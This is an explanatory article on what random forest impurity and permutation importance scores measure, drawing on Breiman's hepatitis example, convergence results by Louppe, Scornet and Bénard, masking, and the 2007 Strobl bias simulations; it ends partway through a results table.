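# What random forest variable importances can and cannot tell a scientist about mechanisms

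## What is a random forest, and how are its importance scores computed?

A random forest is a statistical method that predicts an outcome, called the *response*, from measured variables, called *predictors*, by combining the outputs of many decision trees. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the version that most people now mean by the name, and chemists, ecologists and geneticists soon adopted it. The method handles thousands of predictors at once, needs little tuning and usually predicts well.

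A random forest also gives each predictor a score, its *importance*, which reflects how much the forest's predictions depend on it. Many scientists are most interested in the ranking of predictors by these scores. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), for example, Breiman ran a forest on 81 lymphoma samples with 4,682 gene measurements each. A biologist with data like these wants to know which few genes deserve a closer look. It is easy to then read the top of the list as an account of the mechanism, meaning the causes and intermediate steps that produce the disease. Whether that reading is safe depends on what the scores measure.

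### From one tree to a forest

A decision tree sorts cases into groups through a series of cuts. All the cases start in one group, the root node. The algorithm tries the possible cut points for each predictor (for example, albumin below 3.0 versus 3.0 and above) and picks the cut that makes the two resulting groups as uniform as possible in the response. It then splits each of those groups in the same way, and stops splitting a group when it is uniform or has very few cases. The final groups are the leaves. The cuts assign a new patient to a leaf, and the tree's prediction is the most common class in that leaf, or the average response if the response is a number.

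When there are two classes, the usual measure of a node's uniformity is the Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of ill patients in the node. It is 0 when everyone in the node belongs to the same class and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the classes are evenly mixed. In *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, Biau and Scornet (2015) interpret it as the expected error rate if you guess a patient's class by copying that of a randomly chosen member of the same node. For a numerical response, the variance within the node replaces the Gini impurity.

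Single trees are unstable, because changing a few cases can move the first cut, which changes everything below it. A random forest makes use of this instability by growing many different trees and combining them. The trees differ because of two sources of chance.

Each tree is grown on its own *bootstrap sample*, which the algorithm makes by drawing $n$ times with replacement from the $n$ cases, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. At each node, the algorithm considers only a small random subset of the predictors for the cut. For classification, Biau and Scornet give the usual recommended subset size as the square root of the number of predictors, or about four per node in a study with 19. The R package randomForest grew 500 trees by default when they wrote. The forest predicts a number by averaging its trees' predictions, and a class by majority vote.

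For numerical responses Breiman proved a bound that explains why the randomness pays:

$$\text{error of the forest} \;\le\; \bar\rho \times \text{average error of a tree}$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is a weighted correlation between the errors of two trees, and the bound assumes that each tree's average prediction over the whole population is correct. When trees make errors on different patients, combining their predictions partly cancels those errors. Restricting the candidate predictors at each node makes the individual trees slightly less accurate but also less alike, and the forest as a whole is often more accurate as a result. On a breast cancer data set with 699 cases, the individual trees in Breiman's forest misclassified 6.3% of cases on average, while the forest misclassified 2.9%. The restriction also affects importance scores, because a predictor that would never be chosen over a stronger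 one can still be used for a split when the stronger one is not among the candidates.

Each bootstrap sample leaves out about one-third of the cases. These are the *out-of-bag cases* for the tree grown on that sample, and they can be used to test the tree because they weren't used to grow it. Predicting each case with only the trees grown without it gives an estimate of the forest's error on new cases, without a separate test sample.

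### Impurity importance

Two scores have been standard since Breiman's time, and *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025) still lists them as the most commonly used for random forests. One is a by-product of growing the trees. Every cut lowers impurity by some amount, and the algorithm credits that amount to the predictor it cut on. This is *impurity importance*, also known as mean decrease in impurity or Gini importance:

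$$\text{Imp}(X_j) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\sum_{\substack{t \,\in\, \text{tree } m\\ t \text{ splits on } X_j}} \frac{n_t}{N}\,\Delta(t)$$

$M$ is the number of trees, $N$ the number of cases in the tree's sample, and $n_t$ the number that reach node $t$. The drop $\Delta(t)$ is the node's impurity minus the impurities of the two groups below it, each weighted by its share of the node's cases. The factor $n_t/N$ gives more weight to cuts that sort more cases.

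For example, a tree might start with eight patients at its root, four of them ill, so the impurity there is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Splitting on marker A puts three healthy patients with low values in one group, and four ill patients and one healthy patient with high values in the other. The healthy group has impurity 0. The mixed group has impurity $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$ and holds five-eighths of the patients, so the weighted impurity after the split is $\tfrac{5}{8} \times 0.32 = 0.2$. The impurity drops by 0.3. All eight patients reached this node, so the drop gets full weight and A scores 0.3.

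Marker B then splits the mixed group perfectly, reducing its impurity from 0.32 to 0. Only five of the eight patients reached the node, so B's score is $\tfrac{5}{8} \times 0.32 = 0.2$. The two scores add up to 0.5, the whole impurity of the root, because the leaves have zero impurity. In a forest, the algorithm repeats this calculation for every tree and averages each marker's scores. Some formulas, including Biau and Scornet's criterion for choosing a cut, leave out the factor 2 in the Gini impurity, which halves every score but doesn't change the ranking.

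B's score of 0.2 depends on A. Suppose B is high in every patient except the one healthy patient in the mixed group. A cut on B at the root would then separate only that patient and lower the impurity by just 0.07. The same cut lowers it by 0.2 once A has separated the other three healthy patients.

### Permutation importance

The other standard score starts from a finished forest. If a predictor matters to the forest, scrambling its values should make the predictions worse. The algorithm takes a tree's out-of-bag cases, records the error, shuffles one predictor's values among those cases, and records the error again. *Permutation importance* (mean decrease in accuracy) is the average rise:

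$$\text{Perm}(X_j) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[\text{err}_m(\text{out-of-bag cases, } X_j \text{ shuffled}) - \text{err}_m(\text{out-of-bag cases})\Big]$$

For classification, $\text{err}_m$ is the share of cases that tree $m$ gets wrong; for a numerical response it is the mean squared error.

Take the small tree again, and eight new patients who happen to show exactly the same pattern of markers and illness. The tree classifies all of them correctly. Now shuffle A. Five of its eight values are high, so each patient ends up with a high value with probability 5/8. An ill patient who receives a low value lands among the healthy, which happens with probability 3/8. A healthy patient whose A was low goes wrong with probability 5/8, because a high value sends that patient on to the cut on B, and B is high. The remaining healthy patient comes out right either way. The expected number of errors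 is

$$4 \times \tfrac{3}{8} + 3 \times \tfrac{5}{8} = \tfrac{27}{8},$$

or 3.4 patients out of eight, which gives A a permutation importance of 0.42. The same reasoning for B gives $4 \times \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{7}{8} = \tfrac{11}{8}$ errors and an importance of 0.17.

Both scores rank A first, but A is one and a half times as important as B by impurity and about two and a half times as important by permutation. Neither ratio is wrong, because the two scores are computed differently. Impurity importance adds up how much each split on a predictor reduced the mixing of classes among the training cases, while permutation importance counts the extra mistakes the forest makes on other cases when the predictor's values are shuffled. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) warns users in astronomy that different importance metrics measure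 subtly different things, and that conflating them can lead to wrong conclusions.

The figures for A and B are averages over all possible shuffles, and a single shuffle can give a result far from the average. *Random Jump Forests* (2026), which adapts the score to patients who move between disease states, recommends averaging several shuffles. It also notes that a tree that never cuts on a predictor adds exactly zero to that predictor's score, because the shuffle cannot change the tree's predictions. A useless predictor can also score slightly below zero when a shuffle improves the predictions by chance.

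Published scores also use different scales. Breiman's original version combined the trees' votes first and then reported the *percentage* increase in the forest's out-of-bag error. If the error rises from 10% to 15%, the importance is 50 on that scale and 0.05 on a scale that uses the difference in error rates. Shuffling can also measure a variable's importance for a single patient. In an example from lecture slides hosted by CUSO, a body of universities in western Switzerland, 10% of the relevant trees misclassify one case, and 35% do after one variable is shuffled.

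### Breiman's hepatitis patients

Breiman offered these scores as a way to learn about nature, as well as a diagnostic for programmers. *Statistical Modeling* divides statisticians into two cultures. Data modelers assume a formula for how nature produces the response, estimate its coefficients and interpret them. Algorithmic modelers treat nature's workings as unknown and look for the model that predicts best. Most statisticians at the time were data modelers, and they thought of methods like forests as black boxes, good for little besides prediction. Breiman argued that a model that predicts better imitates nature more closely, and is therefore a better source of information about it. He used variable importance to extract that information, and his leading example came from medicine.

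The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Hepatitis* (1988) dataset has 19 predictors for 155 patients, 32 of whom died. Peter Gregory of Stanford Medical School had identified four predictors as important. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron later ran a similar selection procedure on 500 bootstrap samples and found that none of the four was selected in more than 60% of them, so they warned against taking the original choice too seriously.

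Breiman compared a forest with logistic regression, the standard data model for a yes-or-no outcome. Here, logistic regression calculates the odds of death from a weighted sum of the predictors. He estimated most of the error rates by fitting the model to a random 90% of the patients, testing it on the other 10%, and averaging the results over 100 repetitions.

| Model | Predictors used | Error rate |
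|---|---|---|
| Call everyone a survivor | none | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11, its own top two | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | 12 alone | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression | 17 alone | 19.3% |
| Random forest | all 19 | 12.3% |
| Random forest | 12 alone | 14.3% |
| Random forest | 17 alone | 14.3% |
| Random forest | 12 and 17 | no better than either alone |

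The two predictors with the largest standardized coefficients in the logistic regression, numbers 7 and 11, did worse on their own than no model. The forest's permutation importances ranked predictors 12 and 17 highest, and either one by itself beat the full logistic regression. Breiman identified the predictors only by number. The repository's list counts the outcome as variable 1, so each predictor's number there is one higher than Breiman's, and Efron's published comment on the essay makes the same shift. That identifies 12 as ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and 17 as albumin, a blood protein made by the liver. Both are familiar signs of a failing liver, so it is not very surprising that Breiman found them highly correlated, or that adding the second to the first didn't help.

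This result shows that a forest can find strong predictors that a routine regression analysis misses, but the gap between 17.4% and 12.3% is only about eight of the 155 patients. The data description, *Hepatitis Domain* (1988), lists albumin as missing for 16 patients, twice that number.

Breiman concluded that virtually all of the predictive capability came from a single variable, either 12 or 17. But by the essay's figures, one variable accounts for roughly three-quarters of the forest's gain over predicting that everyone survives (6.3 of 8.3 percentage points).

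Breiman also argued that Diaconis and Efron had found instability because ascites and albumin stand in for each other. A selection procedure picks one or the other, so neither can appear very often. Efron replied that one or the other appeared in 60% of the bootstrap samples, but a single variable, histology (variable 19), appeared in 59%. So the case for ascites and albumin as *the* important variables depends heavily on the forest. When Breiman applied the same permutation score to a logistic regression on the same patients, the ranking changed, and neither variable was in the top three.

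### Four things "important" can mean

Efron asked in what sense variables 12, 17 or 19 are "important" or "not important". Breiman replied that he had puzzled over this on and off for quite a while. He said that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition and had always been defined by whatever procedure people used to compute it. Twenty years later, Hooker and Mentch (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, still found the definition murky and complained that applied work commonly gives none.

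A scientist might want to make at least four kinds of claims about a predictor, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is a *marginal association*, meaning that the predictor carries information about the response when considered alone. In the hepatitis data, for example, a forest given only albumin gets 14.3% of outcomes wrong, compared with 20.6% for predicting that every patient survives. A marginal association may be enough for a doctor who needs a warning sign.

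A *conditional association* describes what a predictor adds to other, stated predictors. Breiman's *Random Forests* gives an example from a diabetes data set with eight predictors. In the standard listing of those data, variable 2 is plasma glucose, variable 6 is body mass index and variable 8 is age. Glucose had by far the highest permutation importance, followed by age and then body mass index. A forest with glucose alone had an error rate of 29.7%. Adding age to glucose lowered the error rate only to 29.4%, while adding body mass index instead lowered it to 26.4%. Body mass index therefore improved on glucose more than age did, despite its lower importance score. Breiman explained that age carries some of the same information as glucose.

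A doctor cannot learn from either kind of association what would happen if somebody intervened. A *causal effect* is the change in the response's distribution when a variable is set from outside rather than merely observed. In a published comment on Breiman's essay, most of which he disagreed with, the statistician David Cox asked what would happen to the yearly number of cancers in the United States if doctors cut the medical use of X-rays by 10%. Researchers cannot read the answer directly from records of who had X-rays and who developed cancer, if only because people who are already ill get more X-rays. Cox argued that the prediction concerns conditions quite different from those that produced the data, and that such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed with him on this. Similarly, a doctor who can forecast a patient's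 survival well from their albumin level still does not know from this whether an infusion of albumin would keep that patient alive.

A *mechanism* is the chain of causes and intermediate steps behind an effect. In rough outline, X-rays cause cancer by breaking strands of DNA. A faulty repair then leaves a mutation in a gene that restrains cell division, and a cell that collects enough such mutations can grow into a tumor. An experiment could establish that radiation causes cancer without revealing any of these steps. A forest can score only measured variables, which may not include the steps that matter.

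Both standard scores are computed from the joint pattern of predictors and responses in observed data, so they are suited to measuring association. Both have known faults; Hooker and Mentch review evidence that impurity importance favors predictors with many possible cut points and that permutation importance shifts when predictors share information. Even without these faults, it wouldn't be obvious which kind of association the scores measure. Marker B in the eight-patient tree had almost no marginal association with illness but a perfect one given A, and its impurity importance of 0.2 came entirely from a cut made after the split on A. If the random choice of candidate predictors had excluded A at the root, B might have been used first and received a much lower score. A forest averages over hundreds of such orderings, and the formulas alone don't show what that average estimates.

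## What would the scores measure if data were unlimited?

An importance score from a real forest reflects both the quantity it estimates and the error from using a limited number of cases and trees. Statisticians separate the two by working out the value the score approaches as the numbers of cases and trees grow without limit. In *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues (2013) derived an exact formula for this value for impurity importance in a simplified kind of forest. The formula uses two ideas from information theory.

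### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If the response $Y$ takes each value $y$ with probability $p(y)$, its entropy is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. A tree can use entropy instead of Gini impurity as its impurity measure.

*Mutual information* is the drop in entropy that comes from learning a predictor's value:

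$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X), \qquad I(X;Y\mid B) = H(Y\mid B) - H(Y\mid B, X).$$

Here $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once you know $X$. In the second formula, $B$ is a set of other predictors, and $I(X;Y\mid B)$ is the information $X$ adds about $Y$ once you know $B$. Neither $I(X;Y)$ nor $I(X;Y\mid B)$ can be negative. $X$ is marginally associated with the response if $I(X;Y)$ is positive, and conditionally associated with it given $B$ if $I(X;Y\mid B)$ is positive. A predictor $X$ is *relevant* if $I(X;Y\mid B)$ is positive for at least one set $B$, which may be empty.

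### An average over every ordering

In the simplified forest, all the variables are categorical. At each node, the algorithm picks a predictor at random from those not yet used on that branch, without looking at the response, and creates one new branch for each of its values. It stops only when every branch has used all $p$ predictors. Louppe and colleagues call these trees *totally randomized*. With entropy as the impurity measure, infinitely many trees and infinitely many cases, the impurity importance of predictor $X_j$ is

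$$\text{Imp}(X_j) = \sum_{k=0}^{p-1} \frac{1}{\binom{p}{k}(p-k)} \sum_{\substack{B \text{ without } X_j\\ |B| = k}} I(X_j;Y\mid B).$$

The inner sum runs over every set of $k$ other predictors. The weights come from the random choice of predictors, as Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, shows in his proof. The chance that a branch uses $k$ particular predictors, in any order, and then $X_j$ is

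$$k! \times \frac{1}{p} \times \frac{1}{p-1} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{p-k},$$

which equals the weight in the formula. The score is therefore what $X_j$ adds to the predictors ahead of it, averaged over every possible ordering. All the sets of a given size together get a weight of $1/p$. In a study with ten predictors, what $X_j$ tells you on its own counts for a tenth of its score, and what it adds to all nine others counts for another tenth. Even in this ideal setting, then, impurity importance is a blend of marginal and conditional association.

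Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, noticed that this formula is the *Shapley value* from game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds, averaged over all the orders in which they could have joined. Here the team is the set of predictors, and the winnings are the information they carry about the response.

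Louppe and colleagues proved that the scores add up to $I(X_1,\dots,X_p;Y)$, the information that all the predictors together carry about the response. A score is zero exactly when the predictor is irrelevant, and adding irrelevant predictors leaves the other scores unchanged. The formula also holds for Gini impurity and for variance, with the average drop in impurity in place of mutual information. Louppe points out, however, that with variance a relevant predictor can also score zero if it affects a numerical response without changing its average, for example by making it more spread out.

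### Two opposite cases with the same scores

Because the score is an average, very different situations can produce the same number. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair coin flips, and $Y$ is their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Neither predictor alone gives any information about $Y$, but the two together determine it. Now suppose $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, and $Y$ equals $X_1$. Either predictor alone determines $Y$, and the other adds nothing. With two predictors, both weights in the formula are ½, so each predictor gets the same score in both cases.

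| Term for $X_1$ | Weight | Exclusive-or | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(X_1;Y)$ | ½ | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| $I(X_1;Y\mid X_2)$ | ½ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Importance of $X_1$ | | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

The terms for $X_2$ are the same by symmetry, so both variables score 0.5 in both cases. A scientist who sees only these scores can't tell whether leaving out one measurement would lose all of the information or none of it. Louppe therefore advises breaking each score down by the size of $B$, which would separate the two cases because the whole score comes from $k=1$ in the first and from $k=0$ in the second.

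The scores also depend on what else the scientist measured. If the exclusive-or data include a second copy of $X_1$, the formula gives each copy 1/6 of a bit and gives $X_2$ 2/3 of a bit. $X_2$ now looks four times as important as $X_1$, although $Y$ still depends on the two in the same way.

### Masking

Ordinary forests split each node on the best of $K$ randomly drawn candidate variables, and totally randomized trees correspond to $K=1$. When $K$ is larger, a strong predictor can keep a slightly weaker one from being used in nodes where the weaker one would have been informative, an effect called *masking*.

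Louppe and colleagues give the example of a noisy copy. To put numbers on it, let $Y$ equal $X_1$, a fair coin flip, and let $X_2$ agree with $X_1$ in 90% of cases. $X_2$ provides 0.53 bits of information about $Y$ on its own, but none once you know $X_1$. Totally randomized trees give $X_1$ a score of 0.73 and $X_2$ a score of 0.27. With $K=2$, every tree splits on $X_1$ first, which leaves no impurity for $X_2$ to remove. The scores become 1 and 0, even though $X_2$ alone predicts $Y$ correctly in 90% of cases.

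Adding a third predictor that is pure noise partly undoes this. With $K=2$, a third of the trees have $X_2$ and the noise as the two candidates at the root. Those trees split on $X_2$ first, which raises its score from 0 to 0.18. So in an ordinary forest, the score of a relevant predictor can depend on how many irrelevant ones the data contain.

Sutera and colleagues report that some of the guarantees hold for any $K$. The scores of fully grown trees still add up to the total information, and irrelevant predictors still score zero. A predictor that carries information beyond all the others combined always scores above zero. A predictor that scores zero therefore adds nothing to the full set of other predictors, but it may still be related to the response.

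Louppe and colleagues also measured masking in a larger example, the seven-segment display of a digital clock. The response is a digit from 0 to 9, each equally likely, and the predictors are the seven lights, each on or off. Together the lights identify the digit, so the scores must add up to $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. The table's "alone" column is $I(X_j;Y)$, which here equals the entropy of the light. The next column applies the formula, and the last two come from simulated forests.

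| Light | Alone | Formula | $K=2$ | $K=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | 0.97 | 0.656 | 0.731 | 0.835 |
| Upper left | 0.97 | 0.581 | 0.663 | 0.799 |
| Middle | 0.88 | 0.542 | 0.525 | 0.412 |
| Upper right | 0.72 | 0.531 | 0.512 | 0.475 |
| Top | 0.72 | 0.412 | 0.362 | 0.306 |
| Bottom | 0.88 | 0.372 | 0.385 | 0.372 |
| Lower right | 0.47 | 0.225 | 0.140 | 0.120 |

The bottom light carries more information by itself than the upper right one but has a much lower score, because the other lights provide most of the same information. As $K$ grows, the two strongest lights gain importance at the expense of most of the others, and at $K=7$ only those two appear at a root. The bottom light passes the top one in the ranking at $K=2$, and by $K=7$ the upper right light has passed the middle one. When Louppe added copies of the lower left light, which had been the most important, its score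 fell with each copy, and with five or more copies it ranked last.

With a limited number of cases, no forest can estimate the information for every set $B$. Louppe and colleagues therefore consider it sensible to concentrate on the most promising predictors, even if this biases the scores, and they don't conclude that everyone should switch to $K=1$.

### When impurity importance divides up the variance

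The formula requires one branch for each value of a predictor. Most forests instead make two-way cuts on numerical predictors and can return to the same predictor many times along a branch. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, analyzed this more realistic kind of tree for numerical responses. He assumed that the predictors are independent and that each one makes its own separate contribution:

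$$Y = m_1(X_1) + m_2(X_2) + \cdots + m_p(X_p) + \text{noise}.$$

Under these conditions, the impurity importance of $X_j$ converges to $\text{Var}[m_j(X_j)]$, the part of the response's variance that comes from that predictor. For example, if $Y = 3X_1 + X_2$ plus noise and both predictors are uniform between 0 and 1, their scores are 9/12 and 1/12. Dividing the scores by the variance of $Y$ turns them into shares of $R^2$, the proportion of variance that the model explains. Many readers of an importance ranking probably assume that it shows these shares.

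Scornet showed that the interpretation fails if either assumption is false. Suppose first that the predictors interact, as in $Y = 4X_1X_2$ plus noise. Even with perfect knowledge of the data's distribution, a tree could equally well split first on either predictor. The predictor used first gets a score of 0.25 for that split, and the other gets 0.31 for the splits just below it. Growing the tree further never closes this gap, so two equally good trees can rank the predictors in opposite orders.

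The disagreement can be far larger when predictors are correlated. In Scornet's example, $Y$ includes the sum $X_1 + X_2$. If their correlation is 0.75, one ideal tree gives $X_1$ a score of 0.271 and $X_2$ a score of 0.021, while another gives the reverse. Only the total, 0.292, has a definite value. Scornet suggests averaging over many shallow trees, hoping to balance the scores, but he has no general formula for the resulting scores.

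He also warns against taking scores from fully grown trees. The trees in Louppe's theorem run out of categories to split on, so with unlimited data each leaf still contains unlimited cases. With numerical predictors, a tree can keep splitting until each leaf contains a single case, however large the data set is. Its scores then add up to the entire variance of the response, including noise, which inflates the scores of some predictors.

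### What permutation importance converges to

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, did the same kind of analysis for permutation importance. They first had to distinguish three definitions of the term, all used in popular software packages of the time. The standard one averages the rise in error over single trees. Another measures the rise in the whole forest's error on a separate test set. The third also uses the whole forest, but predicts each case only with the trees for which that case was out-of-bag.

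Let $m(X)$ be the average response for cases with predictor values $X$, let $X_{-j}$ be all the predictors except $X_j$, and let $X^{\pi}$ be the same case with $X_j$ replaced by a value drawn at random from the population. For numerical responses, the first two definitions converge to $\mathbb{E}[(m(X)-m(X^{\pi}))^2]$, the average squared change in the prediction. Bénard and colleagues split this into three parts:

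$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(m(X)\mid X_{-j})\big]}_{\text{loss without } X_j} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(m(X^{\pi})\mid X_{-j})\big]}_{\text{loss if } X_j \text{ were independent}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\mathbb{E}[m(X)\mid X_{-j}] - \mathbb{E}[m(X^{\pi})\mid X_{-j}]\big)^2\big]}_{\text{shift caused by shuffling}}$$

The first part is the explained variance lost when $X_j$ is removed from the predictors. Dividing this loss by the variance of $Y$ gives the *total Sobol index*, a standard measure that engineers use to study how uncertain inputs affect a system's output. Refit importance estimates the same loss by training a new model without $X_j$. The second part is what the loss would be if $X_j$ were independent of the other predictors. Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for the third part, which is zero for independent predictors and grows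 as they become more dependent. The third definition of permutation importance converges to the first and third parts only.

For example, suppose $Y = X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, where both predictors have variance 1 and the best prediction of one from the other is linear. If they are uncorrelated, the three parts for $X_1$ are 1, 1 and 0. If their correlation is 0.9, the parts are 0.19, 1 and 0.81. The parts sum to 2 in both cases, so $X_1$ has the same permutation importance even though it is largely redundant in the second.

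Whether this is a fault depends on why you want the ranking. Bénard and colleagues distinguish between finding a small set of predictors that predicts well and ranking every influential predictor for experts to study further. Someone with the first aim should drop one of the two correlated predictors, so the constant score of 2 is misleading, but it serves the second aim quite well. This holds whenever the predictors' contributions add up. If the predictors are dependent and also interact, the sum no longer simplifies, and Bénard and colleagues give an example in which permutation importance fails to detect relevant predictors.

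The analysis also assumes that every combination of predictor values can occur. This assumption fails when one predictor is an exact copy of another. Shuffling $X_1$ but not its copy creates cases in which the two disagree. No such cases occur in the training data, so the forest's predictions for them have no basis in the data.

To find a small set of predictors, Bénard and colleagues propose a replacement called the *Sobol-MDA*, which estimates the total Sobol index without training new forests. To score $X_j$, the algorithm sends each case down the existing trees, following both branches wherever a tree splits on $X_j$, so the case ends up in several leaves. The new prediction is the average response of the training cases that reach exactly the same collection of leaves. The score is the resulting rise in the forest's out-of-bag error, divided by the variance of the response. Bénard and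 colleagues proved that this score converges to the total Sobol index even when predictors are dependent and interact. The computing time per predictor doesn't grow with the number of predictors, so the method remains practical with thousands of them, unlike retraining.

The total Sobol index distinguishes the two cases that impurity importance could not. It is 1 for each predictor in the exclusive-or case and 0 for each in the copy case. But a scientist who deleted every predictor with an index of zero would delete both copies and lose all the information. Bénard and colleagues instead recommend eliminating predictors step by step and recomputing the scores after each step. Once one copy is removed, the index of the other rises from 0 to 1.

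### Choosing the target first

Researchers worked out these targets years after scientists had started using the scores. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, argue for defining the quantity first, then estimating it, and then adding statistical guarantees, such as a limit on false positives. They leave the choice of quantity open but propose one minimal requirement, that a predictor's importance should be zero exactly when it carries no information about the response beyond what the other predictors carry. The predictors with nonzero importance then form the *Markov boundary*, the smallest set that makes the others uninformative about the response.

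The total Sobol index meets this requirement under the usual assumption that the noise is independent of the predictors, but Shapley values don't. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated a response that depends on only one of two predictors with a correlation of 0.6, and a popular Shapley-based method gave the other predictor a clearly nonzero importance. The scores from totally randomized trees are also Shapley values, so they fail in the same way. The noisy copy scored 0.27 although it added nothing to the original. Louppe and colleagues consider it a strength that every relevant predictor gets some credit, whereas Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider credit for a predictor that adds nothing of its own a false discovery.

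The statisticians Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman have proposed a third standard, under which correlation between predictors should not affect importance. In a linear model, a predictor's importance would be its squared coefficient. For $Y = X_1 + X_2$, $X_1$ would have an importance of 1 at any correlation, while the explained variance lost by removing it falls to 0.19 when the correlation is 0.9.

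Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the analyst's purpose. A house's floor area and number of rooms carry much of the same information about its price. An analyst who wants to know what each predictor uniquely contributes should lower both scores to account for this overlap, but one who wants to know which predictors are useful for prediction has no reason to. In their experiments, the measures that met the minimal requirement gave zero scores to the same predictors, but measures with different targets could still rank the remaining predictors differently.

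## Why can a meaningless variable rank high?

With unlimited data, an irrelevant predictor has an impurity importance of exactly zero in the forests that Louppe and colleagues analyzed. With real data it usually scores above zero, and it can outrank predictors that matter. The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, demonstrates this with a forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* from passenger data and two added columns of random values. One column has a different number for every passenger, and the other has only three distinct values. Both are unrelated to survival, but the first gets a large importance and the second a much smaller one that is still above zero.

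### More cuts, more luck

Any cut on a meaningless predictor that looks useful does so by chance, so a predictor with more possible cuts is more likely to have one that looks useful.

Suppose a node holds four patients, two of them ill, so its Gini impurity is 0.5. The table shows how much the best cut on a meaningless predictor lowers the impurity, averaged over all the ways two of the four patients could be ill.

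| Meaningless predictor | Possible cuts | Average drop from the best cut |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories, two patients in each | 1 | 0.17 |
| A number, different for each patient | 3 | 0.28 |
| Four unordered categories, one patient in each | 7 | 0.50 |

The four-category predictor always separates the ill from the healthy perfectly, because for any pattern of illness, some grouping of its categories matches it. In general, $k$ unordered categories can be split into two groups in $2^{k-1}-1$ ways, or 511 for 10 categories and 524,287 for 20. A numerical predictor with 120 different values has 119 possible cuts.

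Predictors with many possible cuts therefore gain twice. The algorithm chooses them more often, and each choice adds a larger drop to their score.

### Scoring on the cases that grew the tree

Impurity importance is calculated from the same patients that the algorithm used to choose the cuts, so a cut that separates them well by chance still adds to its variable's score. Scoring the cuts on other patients would reduce this effect. The scores of a fully grown tree add up to the entire variance of the response, so when no predictor is relevant, they attribute all of that variance to meaningless predictors.

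Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, found a formula that makes the problem easy to see. As a case moves down a tree, each split changes its predicted value from the average of the node to the average of one of the two groups below. Adding up the changes from splits on $X_j$ gives that predictor's contribution to the prediction, $f_j(x_i)$ for case $i$. With variance as the impurity measure, the predictor's importance in a tree grown on $n$ cases is

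$$\text{Imp}(X_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_j(x_i)\,y_i,$$

which is the covariance between the contributions and the responses. Suppose a meaningless number happens to separate the two ill patients ($y=1$) from the two healthy ones ($y=0$). The prediction starts at 0.5 for everyone, so the contribution is +0.5 for the ill and −0.5 for the healthy, and the importance is 0.25. Among new patients, the contributions would have no relation to illness, and the same calculation would give zero on average.

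The error is worst in deep trees. No split can have a negative score, so growing a tree further can only add to the importance of meaningless predictors. Li and colleagues proved that, if the irrelevant predictors are independent of the relevant ones, their expected combined score is at most

$$C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m},$$

where $p$ is the number of predictors, $d$ the depth of the tree, $m$ the number of cases in its smallest leaf and $C$ a constant. The tiny leaves of a typical forest make this bound very large. In a simulation with 200 cases, raising the minimum leaf size from 1 to 50 sharply reduced the scores of the four irrelevant predictors.

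### The simulations of 2007

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues had already measured how badly these effects distort rankings, in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007). They simulated data sets of 120 observations with a yes-or-no response and five independent predictors. $X_1$ was normally distributed. $X_2$, $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$ had 2, 4, 10 and 20 equally likely, unordered categories. In the *null case*, the response was a coin flip unrelated to any predictor. In the *power case*, it depended only on $X_2$, the predictor with the fewest possible cuts. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

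Strobl and colleagues compared two functions in the statistical language R. randomForest follows Breiman's method, while cforest grows *conditional inference trees*, which choose the predictor before looking for a cut. At each node, cforest tests each candidate for association with the response and picks the one with the smallest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least that strong. The test allows for the number of categories, so a predictor with 20 categories needs a stronger association than one with two to get the same p-value. They ran both functions on bootstrap samples and on *subsamples*, which contain 63.2% of the cases with no repeats.

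In the null case, all five predictors should score the same. With randomForest, impurity importance strongly favored the numerical predictor and those with many categories. Permutation importance, which uses out-of-bag cases, averaged close to zero for every predictor, but it varied most from run to run for $X_5$. Trees split on $X_5$ more often and nearer the root, so shuffling it changes the predictions for more cases, which can make them more or less accurate. A scientist normally has only one data set, where this variation can put a meaningless predictor at the top of the ranking.

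In the power case, impurity importance failed to identify $X_2$ even when the chance of a "yes" was 30% for one of its values and 70% for the other. Permutation importance did much better. The table shows how often $X_2$ had the highest permutation importance of the five variables. Each column gives the chance of a "yes" for the two values of $X_2$.

| Forest | 45% / 55% | 40% / 60% | 35% / 65% | 30% / 70% |
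|---|---|---|---|---|
| randomForest, bootstrap | 19.4% | 41.3% | 70.1% | 92.8% |
| randomForest, subsamples | 18.6% | 40.0% | 71.0% | 91.9% |
| cforest, bootstrap | 32.4% | 64.8% | 91.0% | 98.9% |
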